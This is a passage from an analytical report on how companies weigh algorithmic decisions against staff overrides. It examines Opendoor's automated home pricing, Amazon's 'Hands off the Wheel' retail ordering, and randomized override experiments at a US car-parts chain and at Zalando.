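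The company also changed its spread, the discount it takes from its valuation of a home. Nejatian said Opendoor used to apply much the same spread to every home, but now made higher offers on homes it expected to sell quickly and stayed cautious on the rest.

His reason was adverse selection. He argued that owners who accept a very low offer often know something bad about the house and want to get rid of it. This agrees with the simulation by Buchak and colleagues, in which lower offers drove away the owners of sound houses. But a narrower spread also leaves Opendoor less money to absorb a wrong valuation or a fall in the market. In a hypothetical case, cutting the spread from 6% to 3% on a $400,000 house would give the owner $12,000 more and leave the company with $12,000 less.

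### The decisions people kept

Managers still decide how wide the spreads should be, which kinds of homes to favour and how fast to buy. Christy Schwartz, who presented the accounts on the November call, said Opendoor aimed to be buying around 6,000 homes a quarter by the end of 2026. A purchasing target and a narrower spread can together affect the average price paid more than any reviewer of single offers can, as Zillow's add-ons showed.

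It is less clear who can override the price of a particular house. Nejatian's description could fit an auditor who can change the price, only stop the purchase, or only report a fault. Opendoor's annual filing, published three months later, suggests that the pricing team can still change the price. Neither source gives the adherence rate, which is how often staff accept the model's price unchanged. Sellers can still deal with a human expert if they want to, but that expert helps with the sale and may not have a say in the price.

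Opendoor had therefore reduced the number of people involved and made the software's output the default. It probably had not removed expert judgement from pricing altogether.

### Complaints about the old management

Nejatian criticised Opendoor's previous leaders at length but said little about how well they valued houses. He said that a dozen employees did nothing but copy information from PDF files into spreadsheets, and that consultants made decisions that belonged to executives. He also said the company behaved like an asset manager trying to predict the economy and had become so cautious that it barely bought homes. *Q3 2025 Open House*, the company's results release, shows 1,169 purchases in the quarter, down from 3,504 a year earlier.

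Schwartz gave a more measured version of the last complaint. She said earlier leaders had chosen wide spreads to limit risk, which left the company selling older homes at poor margins because it had so few new ones.

These criticisms are reasonable, but they concern clerical waste, slow work and managers' appetite for risk. In his prepared remarks, Nejatian did not compare prices set by staff with prices set by the model. Software can copy a PDF faster than a person can, but people still decided how much risk to take, and the new managers chose to take more.

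### Results by quarter

The figures to June 2026 come from Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026). Those for the last quarter come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's filing that gives gross margin but not contribution margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the homes sold and any write-downs.

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Contribution margin | Gross margin | Listed over 120 days | Net loss |
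|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 2.2% | 7.2% | 51% | $90 million |
| October–December 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 1.0% | 7.7% | 33% | $1,096 million |
| January–March 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 4.4% | 10.0% | 10% | $173 million |
| April–June 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 5.8% | 9.7% | 9% | $162 million |
| July–September 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | – | 3.7% | 18% | $218 million |

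Most of the billion-dollar loss at the end of 2025 came from a $933 million charge for retiring debt, not from buying and selling houses. The low contribution margin in the same quarter is also a poor guide to the new system, because Opendoor was selling homes it had bought under the old one. Schwartz had warned investors to expect this.

Another weakness of contribution margin as a test of pricing is that it covers only homes Opendoor has sold and leaves out write-downs on those it still owns. A company that buys both good and bad houses will usually sell the good ones first, so its margin can look healthy while it still owns the bad ones.

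### The case for automation

By the summer of 2026, Opendoor could make a strong case for its approach. Its contribution margin in the second quarter was 5.8%, up from 4.4% a year earlier, and it had bought two and a half times as many homes. It did this in a housing market it described as one of the most challenging in decades. Across the market, 27% of homes for sale had been listed for more than 120 days, three times the share among Opendoor's homes.

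Results grouped by month of purchase are better evidence than quarterly totals because they separate new purchases from old stock. Homes bought in October 2025, soon after the change, were selling more than twice as fast as those bought in October 2024, according to Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House*. Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) called the homes bought for cash in the last quarter of 2025, and those bought in January 2026, the best groups in its history outside the Covid period. The company's write-downs also fell, from $34 million in the first half of 2025 to $23 million in the first half of 2026, even though it held more homes at the end of the later period.

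A plausible explanation for these results is that collecting the same inspection data on every house gives the model more consistent information than different inspectors' notes. The company can then better distinguish safe houses from risky ones and afford to offer more for the safe ones, so more of their owners accept. Those houses sell quickly and cost less to hold, which leaves money for higher offers on the next ones.

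Automation also saved labour. Opendoor put its operations expense at $3,000 for each home bought in the second quarter of 2026, down from $8,400 a year earlier. That comparison is somewhat flattering, because the company was mostly selling in 2025 and mostly buying in 2026. If the expense covers work on sales as well as purchases, it fell by a fifth, from about $2,400 to $1,950 per transaction, which is still a useful saving. Total operations expense supports the company's claim well, since it fell slightly while purchases rose from 1,757 homes to 4,378.

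Some of the evidence is weaker. When half of a group of homes has sold, the unsold half probably contains most of the problems, and Opendoor itself noted that its newer purchases were still early in their sell-through. The first groups were also small, and a company buying a couple of hundred homes a week can be choosier than one buying nearly twice as many. The share of homes listed for over 120 days also falls automatically when purchases rise. If 100 of 1,000 listings are old and the company adds 1,000 new ones, the share drops from 10% to 5% even if none of the old homes sell.

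### August's forecast and November's results

On 4 August 2026 Opendoor told investors that it could become profitable without a recovery in the housing market. It said that at its current volume and costs it would be profitable over the twelve months from the end of 2026, even if contribution margins declined. By profit it meant adjusted net income, which excludes share-based pay and some other items.

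Opendoor forecast that third-quarter revenue would rise at least 20% from a year earlier, to about $1.1 billion, with a contribution margin of 4% to 4.5%. Revenue rose 11.7%, to $1.02 billion. In November management acknowledged that it was behind on its profit goal and blamed a slower housing market. The shares fell 22% the next day (Liverance, 2026, *Opendoor Director Dana Hamilton Just Cast a Vote of Confidence*).

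The August and November statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a business can manage without a recovery and still be hurt when conditions get worse. But investors who heard in August that the model reached profit "without relying on market tailwinds" could reasonably have expected it to withstand more than two months of rising mortgage rates.

### What caused the fall

Much of the net loss came from share-based pay, which doesn't reflect how well Opendoor priced homes. 24/7 Wall St. reported $96 million of this pay in the third quarter, slightly below the total of roughly $110 million that Opendoor had forecast. The pay and a $53 million write-down of unsold homes account for $149 million of the $218 million loss. 24/7 Wall St. also attributes the drop in gross margin to both charges, but in Opendoor's accounts the pay appears to fall mainly under overheads, which gross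 margin excludes.

The write-down bears on pricing. Without it, gross margin would have been about 8.9%, compared with 11.3% on the same basis in the first half of the year. The margin on homes Opendoor sold therefore fell by roughly 2.4 percentage points, and most of the overall decline came from homes it had not yet sold. Some decline is normal at that time of year. Opendoor says its contribution margin has usually dropped by nearly 5 percentage points between the second and third quarters.

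The write-down averages about $10,900 across the 4,865 homes Opendoor bought in the quarter, compared with $31,400 by the same calculation for Zillow's last full quarter of buying. Opendoor's trouble was therefore much milder, at least up to September. A write-down also doesn't show that the model was wrong on average, because accounting rules require a company to mark down the homes it expects to sell at a loss but not to mark up the others.

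Mortgage rates are the most obvious outside cause. Brian Bair, chief executive of Offerpad, a smaller iBuyer, said that rates rose from roughly 6.7% in early August to about 7.4% by early October (Johansen, 2026, *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). On a 30-year loan of $320,000, that adds about $150 to the monthly payment. Offerpad's revenue of $78.1 million was 13% below the bottom of its August forecast, a bigger miss than Opendoor's. Since the two companies had different policies and fell short in the same weeks, the market probably contributed a good deal to both misses.

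Offerpad responded differently, demanding wider margins and refusing to complete some purchases already under contract when they no longer met them. It reported minimal write-downs, a gross margin of 8.3% and only 2.6% of its homes as aged. These results don't clearly show that caution worked, because Offerpad had bought 605 homes during the quarter and held just 684 at the end of it, so nearly all of its stock could have been too new to count as aged. About 35% of its transactions were also services for a fee, such as listing a home for its owner, which required none of its own money to be put into the house. Offerpad is also an iBuyer, so the comparison is between two buying policies, not between software and people.

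Opendoor was also buying much faster than it sold. In September 2025, its unsold homes would have taken under four months to clear at that quarter's rate of sales. By June 2026 the figure was seven months, and by September it was more than eight. Growth alone pushes the figure up, since a newly bought house needs repairs before anyone can buy it. But the larger backlog of homes left more money exposed when rates rose. Opendoor held $2.57 billion of homes at the end of September, and a 1% fall in their value would cost it about $26 million, half of its contribution profit in the second quarter.

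Nejatian had said that Opendoor would work like a market maker, a trader who earns a small margin on each of many quick trades without betting on where prices are heading. But a market maker in shares can often sell within minutes, while a company with eight months of houses in stock is exposed to changes in the economy even if it doesn't intend to bet on them.

There are also signs of pricing or selection errors. A home that had been listed for more than 120 days on 30 September must have gone on sale by about 2 June, two months before rates began to climb. The share of such homes doubled during the quarter while the total stock grew by 39%, so their number probably rose almost threefold. Buyers had passed over these houses in June and July, when borrowing was cheaper. Opendoor may have paid too much for them, asked too much, or chosen houses that few people wanted. Mortgage rates alone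 can hardly explain the increase, though seasonal weakness could account for some of it.

The most likely explanation is a combination of these causes. Opendoor bought quickly at narrower margins, some of its spring purchases were already selling slowly, and interest rates then rose while it held an unusually large number of homes. Company totals cannot show how much of the damage came from the model's valuations.

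### No comparison group

Judging whether removing people helped would require knowing what Opendoor's old reviewers would have offered for the same houses. The company changed its spreads, inspections, marketing and sales channels at about the same time. It also expanded Cash Now, More Later, in which the seller receives part of the money later. Opendoor says this puts much less of its capital at risk per home. Any of these changes could have raised margins even if the staff had stayed the same.

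The results show that a company can buy more than 4,000 homes in a quarter with far fewer people handling each contract, and can do so for several months without obvious damage to its margins. This is evidence against the view that automated buying must fail as soon as specialists have a smaller role, but it is only weak evidence that the model prices houses better than the specialists did.

Opendoor could run the missing test of its pricing. In October 2025 it tried a new way of selling directly to the company on more than 2,000 newly created accounts, and Nejatian reported that it converted six times as well as the older route through agents and other channels. Owners go ahead more often when an offer is too high, so the conversion rate doesn't show whether Opendoor paid the right price. To test pricing the same way, the company could send a random sample of houses to experienced reviewers,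 let the software price the others with a single auditor, and compare the resale results a year later, including homes still unsold.

### When the market turns

The usual objection to automated pricing is that good results in a calm market are weak evidence that it will work in a volatile one. Like Zillow's analysts, a model relies on past sales, so when demand drops suddenly, it keeps valuing houses at the old prices until enough new sales come in. A person who reads that mortgage rates have jumped can react the same day.

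This objection has some merit in Opendoor's case. The company's good results came in a weak market, which is to its credit, but a market that stays weak is easier to learn than one that changes. In the third quarter of 2026, the market changed abruptly for the first time under the new system, and stale listings and write-downs both rose.

The quarter is an imperfect test of the software, however, because of its timing. Opendoor already had 2,310 homes under contract at the end of June. If all of those purchases went through, nearly half of the homes it bought that quarter were priced before rates started rising. No valuation method could have predicted the increase with confidence. The company could have reconsidered the contracts in August, as Offerpad did with some of its own. A rule or a management decision could have covered hundreds of houses at once, without an appraiser for each one.

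Opendoor's earlier managers saw a difficult market, widened their spreads and nearly stopped buying homes. They ended with a contribution margin of 2.2% and more than half of their listings over 120 days old. A manager with the authority to slow the system down would have helped in August 2026, but that same authority had probably cost the company money a year earlier.

Opendoor expects contribution profit to fall again in the last quarter of 2026 while it concentrates on selling the homes it owns. It forecasts a loss of $70 million to $85 million before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay. At the end of September it owned about 7,600 homes, nearly all bought under the new system. It now has to sell them to buyers who face higher mortgage rates than those in effect when it priced many of the homes.

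## Amazon: retail buyers discouraged from changing the system's orders

Amazon made a similar change to how it bought household goods about ten years before Opendoor did so for houses. Under a programme called Hands off the Wheel, it moved demand forecasting, ordering, pricing and some supplier negotiation from staff to software, then pressed staff not to change the software's decisions.

Most of the public evidence comes from Amazon and its former employees. Bloomberg interviewed current and former staff for a 2018 report, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, covered the programme in *How Amazon Automated Work and Put Its People to Better Use* (Harvard Business Review, 2020) and in his book *Always Day One*.

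### From advice to default

Amazon's buyers are called vendor managers. A vendor manager who worked with the detergent brand Tide, for example, decided how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price and placed the orders, according to *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, a book extract in TheWrap.

In 2012 Amazon's leaders began to ask whether software could do this work. Ralf Herbrich, who joined as director of machine learning that November, took on the effort, which staff nicknamed Project Yoda. He told Kantrowitz that textbook methods worked on perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of Amazon's human buyers.

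Amazon also ran live randomised trials lasting several months, which Deepak Bhatia, who heads its supply chain software team, describes in Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*. The company let algorithms manage some media products and managed others in the traditional way. Staff could override the algorithms but did so for only a small percentage of decisions. Around 2014 Amazon fully automated the trial categories, and over the next few years it extended the system across the retail business.

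Kantrowitz describes more resistance. By 2015 vendor managers could see the software's predictions in their ordering tools and override them, and he writes that many did, "setting back progress". The two accounts may describe different categories, or both could be true of the same one, since overriding the software on 1% of 20 million products would still mean 200,000 overrides.

After the project became Hands off the Wheel in 2015, senior managers set targets for the share of work that employees should leave entirely to the software. One former employee told Kantrowitz that the target for 2016 was 80% of all their activity. Bloomberg's sources said anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and the push to automate made people reluctant to try. Kantrowitz reports that in some cases a vendor manager needed approval for an override from a category manager, a much more senior executive.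 Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, said management gradually stopped buyers from deciding what to order for big holidays.

A target like this discourages good overrides along with bad ones. A buyer who has sound reasons to change 25 out of 100 decisions will miss an 80% target if they make all 25 changes. By 2018, according to Kantrowitz, the programme was business as usual. Neither he nor Bloomberg gives the adherence rate, so it is unclear how rare overrides had become.

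In about 2016, Amazon also stopped having vendor managers negotiate the terms of "lightning deals", its short promotional sales, with suppliers. Suppliers instead entered their offers in an online portal, where software decided whether to accept a deal and how many units to buy.

### The argument that overrides stop the system learning

Herbrich's reason for limiting overrides was that the system couldn't learn unless it made its own decisions. If a buyer doubles the system's order and the product sells well, the company doesn't directly see whether the smaller order would have run out.

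Later work at Amazon weakens this argument. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) replay past demand and prices to calculate how any ordering rule would have performed, regardless of who placed the original orders. When a product was out of stock, they estimate the lost sales from visits to its web page. If 5% of visitors buy a product when it is available and 400 people visit while it is sold out, the estimate is 20 lost sales. With records like these, software can also learn from the weeks when people overrode its orders.

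Discouraging overrides can also waste private information. In Bloomberg's example, a manager increased an order because the brand had told Amazon about a coming marketing campaign. The campaign is like the broken leg in Meehl's example. If the manager decides that justifying the override isn't worth the trouble, Amazon may run out of stock.

A better solution would be to record the campaign as data that the software can use, but this is hard to do for millions of products. In 2022 Amazon was still working on it for the independent merchants who keep stock in its warehouses. A merchant may know, for instance, that it has developed a blockbuster product, but Piyush Saraogi, the vice president responsible for the service, told Amazon Science that using such information at scale was "unchartered territory".

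### How well it worked

Kantrowitz considers the programme a success, largely because many of the vendor managers went on to become product or programme managers and developed new services. Dilip Kumar, who had run pricing and promotions, helped create the checkout-free Amazon Go shops. Amazon (2020) promoted the article on its company blog. Kwon, whose freedom to order had shrunk, told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model".

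The programme saved labour. Herbrich said that a vendor manager could once handle a few hundred products and now handled between 10,000 and 100,000, although an Amazon spokesperson said that he meant these numbers only as an example. Another former employee told Kantrowitz about product categories where the staff had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years.

There is much less evidence on the quality of the orders. Amazon says full automation kept more products in stock and reduced costs, but its account gives no figures. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* reports a 15-fold improvement in forecast accuracy, but the comparison is with older software, and the article does not explain how the company measured accuracy. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says on a current page that the supply chain system saves hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but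 does not say compared with what.

Amazon's researchers have published results from three randomised trials of newer ordering software. The first covered 10,000 products over 26 weeks. Madeka and colleagues reported that the software reduced stock by about 12%, give or take 6 percentage points, with no clear change in revenue. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) reports a 15.2% reduction in the same trial and adds two more trials, each covering thousands of products for several months. Its measure of performance, called "reward", is sales revenue minus the cost of the stock bought.

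| Trial | Stock held | Sales | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15.2% | no clear change | no clear change |
| 2 | +11.1% | +3.4% | +3.5% |
| 3 | +3.3% | +1.8% | +2.7% |

These are careful experiments, but in all three the control group used Amazon's existing automated rule, which orders enough to bring stock up to a target level. They show that the software was still improving, but not whether it orders better than a vendor manager.

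Bhatia's early trials and Herbrich's simulations compared software with people, but neither account gives the results. The main public evidence that the software orders better than people did is therefore that Amazon has kept using it. This is some evidence, because Amazon saw the results and could have reversed the change. But a company might reasonably keep software that orders slightly worse than a specialist if each specialist can manage only a few hundred products.

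### The white socks

Herbrich's team once found that the forecasting system was "missing predictions" on some basic fashion products, such as white socks, according to another extract from Kantrowitz's book in TheWrap. The phrase could mean that the forecasts were wrong or that there were none. Herbrich was incredulous, because white socks should be easy to forecast. He ordered a review of the system's input data, which found 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings or non-standard spellings. After staff standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal.

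The spellings probably caused the fault by splitting up the sales history, though Kantrowitz doesn't explain how. Suppose customers buy 12,000 pairs of white socks a year, and the records contain 60 versions of "white". Software that treats each version as a separate colour would count 60 slow-selling products, averaging 200 sales each, instead of one with steady demand.

A vendor manager could have typed in a sensible order, but that would have corrected only one decision. The software would have made the same mistake the next week, and for other products with misspelled colours. If there were 1,000 such products and Amazon ordered each one weekly, staff would have had to make 52,000 corrections a year. Cleaning up the colour list corrected the model and all its later orders.

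Overrides can hide a fault like this one, since nobody investigates a product that is always in stock, but they can also help reveal it if the company records them. If many buyers keep raising orders for plain clothing, for example, something is probably wrong with the clothing data. Amazon's targets gave staff a reason to make fewer overrides, so they may have removed some of this evidence.

When the system lacks a fact that affects only a few orders, such as a supplier's campaign next week, it is reasonable for a buyer to override those orders. A misspelled colour affects every order that uses it, so it makes more sense to correct the model.

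The episode is a single anecdote from the person in charge, with no figures for the forecasts before and after. The person who spotted the fault also had the authority to order a review, which an ordinary buyer may not have had. Still, Herbrich said vendor managers' work had also shifted from deciding how many units to buy to working out which inputs were wrong.

However, experts don't always improve a model by changing its inputs. For years, Amazon's forecasters chose by hand which data to feed the software. Amazon scientist Ruofeng Wen said that some of these inputs were redundant and others useless. A later model, published in 2018, learned from the raw data and outperformed a dozen older systems designed for different product lines.

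Changing the model is also riskier than changing an order, because a bad change affects every order the model makes. Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon's inventory planning system* describes three live experiments between 2018 and 2020, in which Amazon tested a new system for buying and placing stock. The first experiment cut costs, but in the second, "most things didn't work as expected", said Yan Xia, one of the scientists. The team fixed the bugs before the third experiment, and the system went live in 2020.

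The same team had to adapt quickly when the pandemic disrupted supplies. Amazon had been using a tool to ration warehouse space in about two countries for eight weeks a year. According to AWS's *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic*, scientists reworked it to run all year in about a dozen countries. They also changed the inventory software to prioritize urgent items such as baby food over items such as camera lenses. The experts applied their judgement about an unusual situation by changing the system's rules instead of individual orders.

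### Why mistakes cost Amazon less

Amazon could risk a failed experiment partly because most of its mistakes are small. If it orders 100 too many packs of socks at $5 each and has to sell them for half that, it loses $250. A company that overpays by 10% on a $400,000 house loses $40,000.

Amazon also finds out about mistakes sooner than a house buyer, who may wait months for a resale price. Madeka and colleagues' system reviews stock every week, so if the last order was too big, the next can be smaller or zero.

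Adverse selection is also weaker, because a supplier will usually ship an order whether it is too large or too small. Amazon's errors are therefore more likely to cancel out across thousands of products. Lightning deals are a partial exception, because suppliers choose which products to offer and may know that some are selling badly elsewhere.

Amazon can often recover some of the cost of excess stock. Its supply chain system sets markdowns, and Madeka and colleagues' formulation allows returns to suppliers as negative orders. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) study software that jointly decides how much stock to buy and how much to remove. These remedies still cost money, and Bloomberg noted that ordering too much can force a retailer into expensive clearance sales.

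Amazon is still exposed to a small error repeated across its whole catalogue. Salal Humair, a vice president on the supply chain team, said a change of a few percentage points in the company's total forecast equals several warehouses' worth of products. As with house offers, checking orders one at a time would seldom reveal such an error.

### Retail automation in 2025 and 2026

Amazon still relies on the system, which powers its buying and stock placement worldwide, according to Inside Retail (2025). Other retailers have also automated much of this work. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that by October 2025, one algorithm was managing the restocking of every product that the Chinese company Alibaba itself sold to consumers on its platform.

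Amazon's careers page, *Buying, Planning, and In-Stock Management*, lists jobs for buyers, planners and in-stock managers, but doesn't specify how far they can change the software's orders. Experts still have to explain the system's decisions. In 2022 Humair said that hundreds of people were answering questions such as why a merchant's stock had changed, and that the investigations took hundreds of hours. Amazon may automate some of this diagnostic work, which it left to people when it automated ordering. An undated job advertisement from the company describes a new team that will use AI agents to automate some of these "deep dive" tasks.

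Amazon has a similar dispute in its warehouses, where software recommends how many workers to put on each task. Managers have repeatedly overridden it, according to a Business Insider report summarised in BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. They complained that it moved people away from urgent work and ignored differences between workers. Amazon replied that the messages Business Insider had seen reflected only a few managers' experience. Its internal plans make "hard enforcement" of the software's recommendations a goal for 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). As with the vendor managers, Amazon began with recommendations and turned to stricter controls when staff didn't follow them.

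Amazon discouraged its retail buyers from changing the system's orders, but it increased human involvement in its retail website after four serious incidents in a single week in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the company did so after an AI agent gave inaccurate advice based on an old internal wiki. A website fault can stop customers from buying anything, whereas a bad order for a product such as socks leaves Amazon with excess stock.

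## Retail experiments that measured managers' overrides

Amazon's published trials compared new ordering software with old, so they could not measure what its buyers' changes were worth. A US chain of car-parts shops and Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tested this directly by deciding at random whether their managers' overrides would take effect. Researchers then compared the profits. On average, overrides lost money at the car-parts chain and made no clear difference at Zalando. At both companies, some kinds of override raised profit and others lowered it. A third study, at the fashion chain Zara, helps explain why managers override at all, though it was not a randomised experiment.

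These studies concern which goods to stock and what to charge shoppers. None tested what a company pays for a house or any other single large purchase.

### Why overridden products are a bad comparison

A simple comparison of the products that managers repriced with those they left alone makes Zalando's managers look bad. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. Per euro of revenue, overridden products earned less than half as much profit as the rest.

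But Zalando's managers override the model's price when they think they can improve on it, often because a product is selling worse than expected and too much stock is left. Such products would probably have earned less at any price. The comparison is therefore subject to selection bias, because it mixes the effect of the override with the effect of the problem that prompted it.

Suppose a shop sells 100 products. Eighty sell normally, and the other 20 are overstocked. The manager gives a deeper discount to exactly those 20.

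| | Products | Profit per product at the model's price | Profit per product at the manager's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 80 | $100 | – |
| Overridden | 20 | $40 | $50 |

Each override raises what a product earns from $40 to $50. But the shop's accounts show only $50 for each overridden product and $100 for each of the others, so each override seems to lose $50. That gap combines the effect of the override with the difference that would have existed anyway: $10 − $60 = −$50. The shop cannot separate the two because it never charged the model's price for the 20 products and so never saw the $40. The bias can also work in managers' favor, since one who mostly changes the prices of bestsellers will look skilled even if the changes do nothing.

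Random assignment provides the missing figure. The manager proposes the same 20 overrides, and a coin toss decides whether each one goes through. About ten products earn $50 and about ten earn $40. Chance alone determined which products were in each group, so the $10 difference measures the effect of the overrides. Real products vary far more than these, so an experiment needs thousands of them for chance differences between the groups to average out.

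A correct average can still lead a company to the wrong policy. If ten of the 20 overrides gained $50 each and the other ten lost $30 each, the average would be the same $10. Allowing all 20 would earn the shop $200, while allowing only the good ones would earn $500. To tell them apart in advance, the company needs information it has before the results come in, such as the age of the product. Sorting overrides by their results doesn't help, because luck alone will produce some winners.

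### Car parts: products the tool wanted to drop

A car has about 30,000 parts, and most of them fit only one model. A shop sells a typical part about once a year, but a customer whose car has broken down will go elsewhere if the shop doesn't have it. The auto parts chain therefore built a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to flag weak products for removal from particular stores. Its buyers, known as merchants, rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

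The company wanted to know whether the merchants overrode the tool out of stubbornness or knowledge. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha describe the resulting experiment in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). For each product, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchant in the other 85%. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products. The main analysis used only the 4,397 that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores, because the others had too few stores to compare.

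The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised it by more than 23% on new products but lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The split by product age is better supported than the average loss. In several of the researchers' checks, the average loss was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if overrides had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance up to 10% of the time. The gain on new products was significant at the 1% level in every check.

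Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the gain to private information. While a car is under warranty, its owner has it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts from makers such as Bosch. Those makers also supply the chain, and they know which parts of a new model are selling before the chain has sold any. Merchants told the researchers that they discuss this with suppliers all the time. This information resembles Meehl's broken leg, an important fact missing from the formula's data. The tool already has a sales history for parts that have been on sale for years.

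That explanation comes from interviews, and the experiment did not test it separately. The trial also let merchants override the tool only to save a product it had marked for removal, so the results do not show whether merchants can spot products that the tool wrongly keeps.

### A second car-parts experiment with the opposite average

In 2025 Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele published another large experiment at a US car-parts chain, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. This time merchants could change the demand forecast that went into the stocking algorithm, but the algorithm still determined what to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than under full automation.

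The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, typically by 10% to 20%.

Ranked by the gross margin they had earned in the previous year, the top tenth of products accounted for about two thirds of the net gain in profit from the merchants' changes, and the top fifth for 97%. Lower down the ranking, between the 20th and 40th percentiles, the changes reduced profit. The merchants may have taken more care over products that earned more. They also did better with large suppliers, which may have more information to share, and with new products. Their changes cut the average squared error of the forecasts by 61% for new products but barely affected accuracy for established products as a whole.

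The appendix also explains why a person with real knowledge can still make a forecast worse. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change. The variance of the new error is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η).

The second term is always positive because every change adds its own noise. The third is negative when changes tend to be in the opposite direction from the error. Ignoring constant bias, the merchant helps only if Cov(ε, η) is less than −½ Var(η).

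For example, suppose an algorithm's forecast is always wrong by ten units, too high half the time and too low the other half. A merchant who can tell the direction of the error 60% of the time has useful information. But if the merchant moves each forecast by ten units, the error vanishes in 60% of cases and doubles to 20 units in the other 40%, so the average squared error rises from 100 to 160. Ten-unit changes would improve the forecasts only if the merchant were right more than 75% of the time. At 60% accuracy, moving each forecast by only two units would reduce the average squared error to 96. Weak information therefore justifies only a small change, and the improvement may not be worth the merchant's time.

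The merchants in the experiment passed this test because their changes removed more variance from the forecast error (4,130) than they added (2,361).

Overrides lost money in the first experiment and made money in the second. In the first, merchants had the final say over products that the tool had already rated as weak. In the second, they supplied one number that the algorithm turned into a stocking decision, which may have limited the damage from a bad guess. The mix of products also differed and could also explain the opposite results, and neither experiment separates the two explanations. In both experiments, merchants added the most value on new products. The results for mature products conflict, because the later study found a gain on established products with high margins.

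### Zalando: blocking managers' discounts

Zalando's model sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Every week it forecasts demand at 15 discount levels and chooses the prices that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Limits stop it from changing a price too sharply from one week to the next.

Category managers, each responsible for a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then override the result, though in practice only by lowering prices further. They also propose the same discount in every country, whereas the model sets each country's price separately. Pricing managers approve the proposals in batches of up to thousands of products, checking the overall level of discounts rather than individual prices.

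Huelden, Jascisens, Lars Roemheld and Tobias Werner ran two experiments on this system. Before the first, they used the company's forecasts to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the model's price, and ranked the proposed overrides by the difference. To limit the risk to the business, they tested only the worse half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries, or about 125,000 product-country combinations. They sorted these into groups of similar items and randomly chose half the groups. For 15 days Zalando blocked the overrides in those groups and let them through in the rest. Keeping similar items together was meant to make shoppers less likely to switch between a blocked product and an unblocked one. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

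The second experiment covered Zalando's whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, and lasted 13 days. Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table covers the roughly 7% of product-country combinations for which managers had approved overrides.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half only | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
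| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The last row is the best evidence in the managers' favor. Blocking the more promising half of their discounts cost Zalando about a third of the profit on those products. Managers may have known about a change in fashion that did not yet show in the sales data. The researchers also suggest that guardrails sometimes kept the model from making a worthwhile discount, and that the managers' overrides bypassed them.

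The 237% increase is a poor guide to how large a gain to expect from blocking overrides, because it is a percentage of a very small profit. Many of these products were earning almost nothing at the managers' prices, and those in one half of the sample, presumably the half with the worse predictions, were losing money. In the second experiment, blocking the same kind of override in the worse half also raised profit, but only by 11%, which could be due to chance. The managers' discounts were smaller in that experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

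The estimated average effect of blocking all overrides, −13%, is also uncertain. Its margin of error is about 17 points either way, so blocking them all might have reduced Zalando's profit on these products by more than a quarter or raised it slightly. "No significant effect" here means that even an experiment of this size could not show whether blocking all overrides raises or lowers profit.

Both trials were short. When Zalando blocked a discount, it sold fewer items at a higher price and had more stock left at the end of the fortnight. If it later had to clear that stock cheaply, the managers' discounts were better than they looked. Fashion managers often cut prices to avoid such clearances, so the trials' short length matters more here than it would for goods that keep their value.

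When Zalando blocked overrides, prices varied more between countries, which shows that managers had been setting more uniform prices than the model would. A manager who sets one discount for a dozen countries discards the information about each country's shoppers that the model uses. Some overrides may do harm more because of this simplification than because the manager misjudged the product. If so, letting managers change the price in one country at a time might help, though neither experiment tested this.

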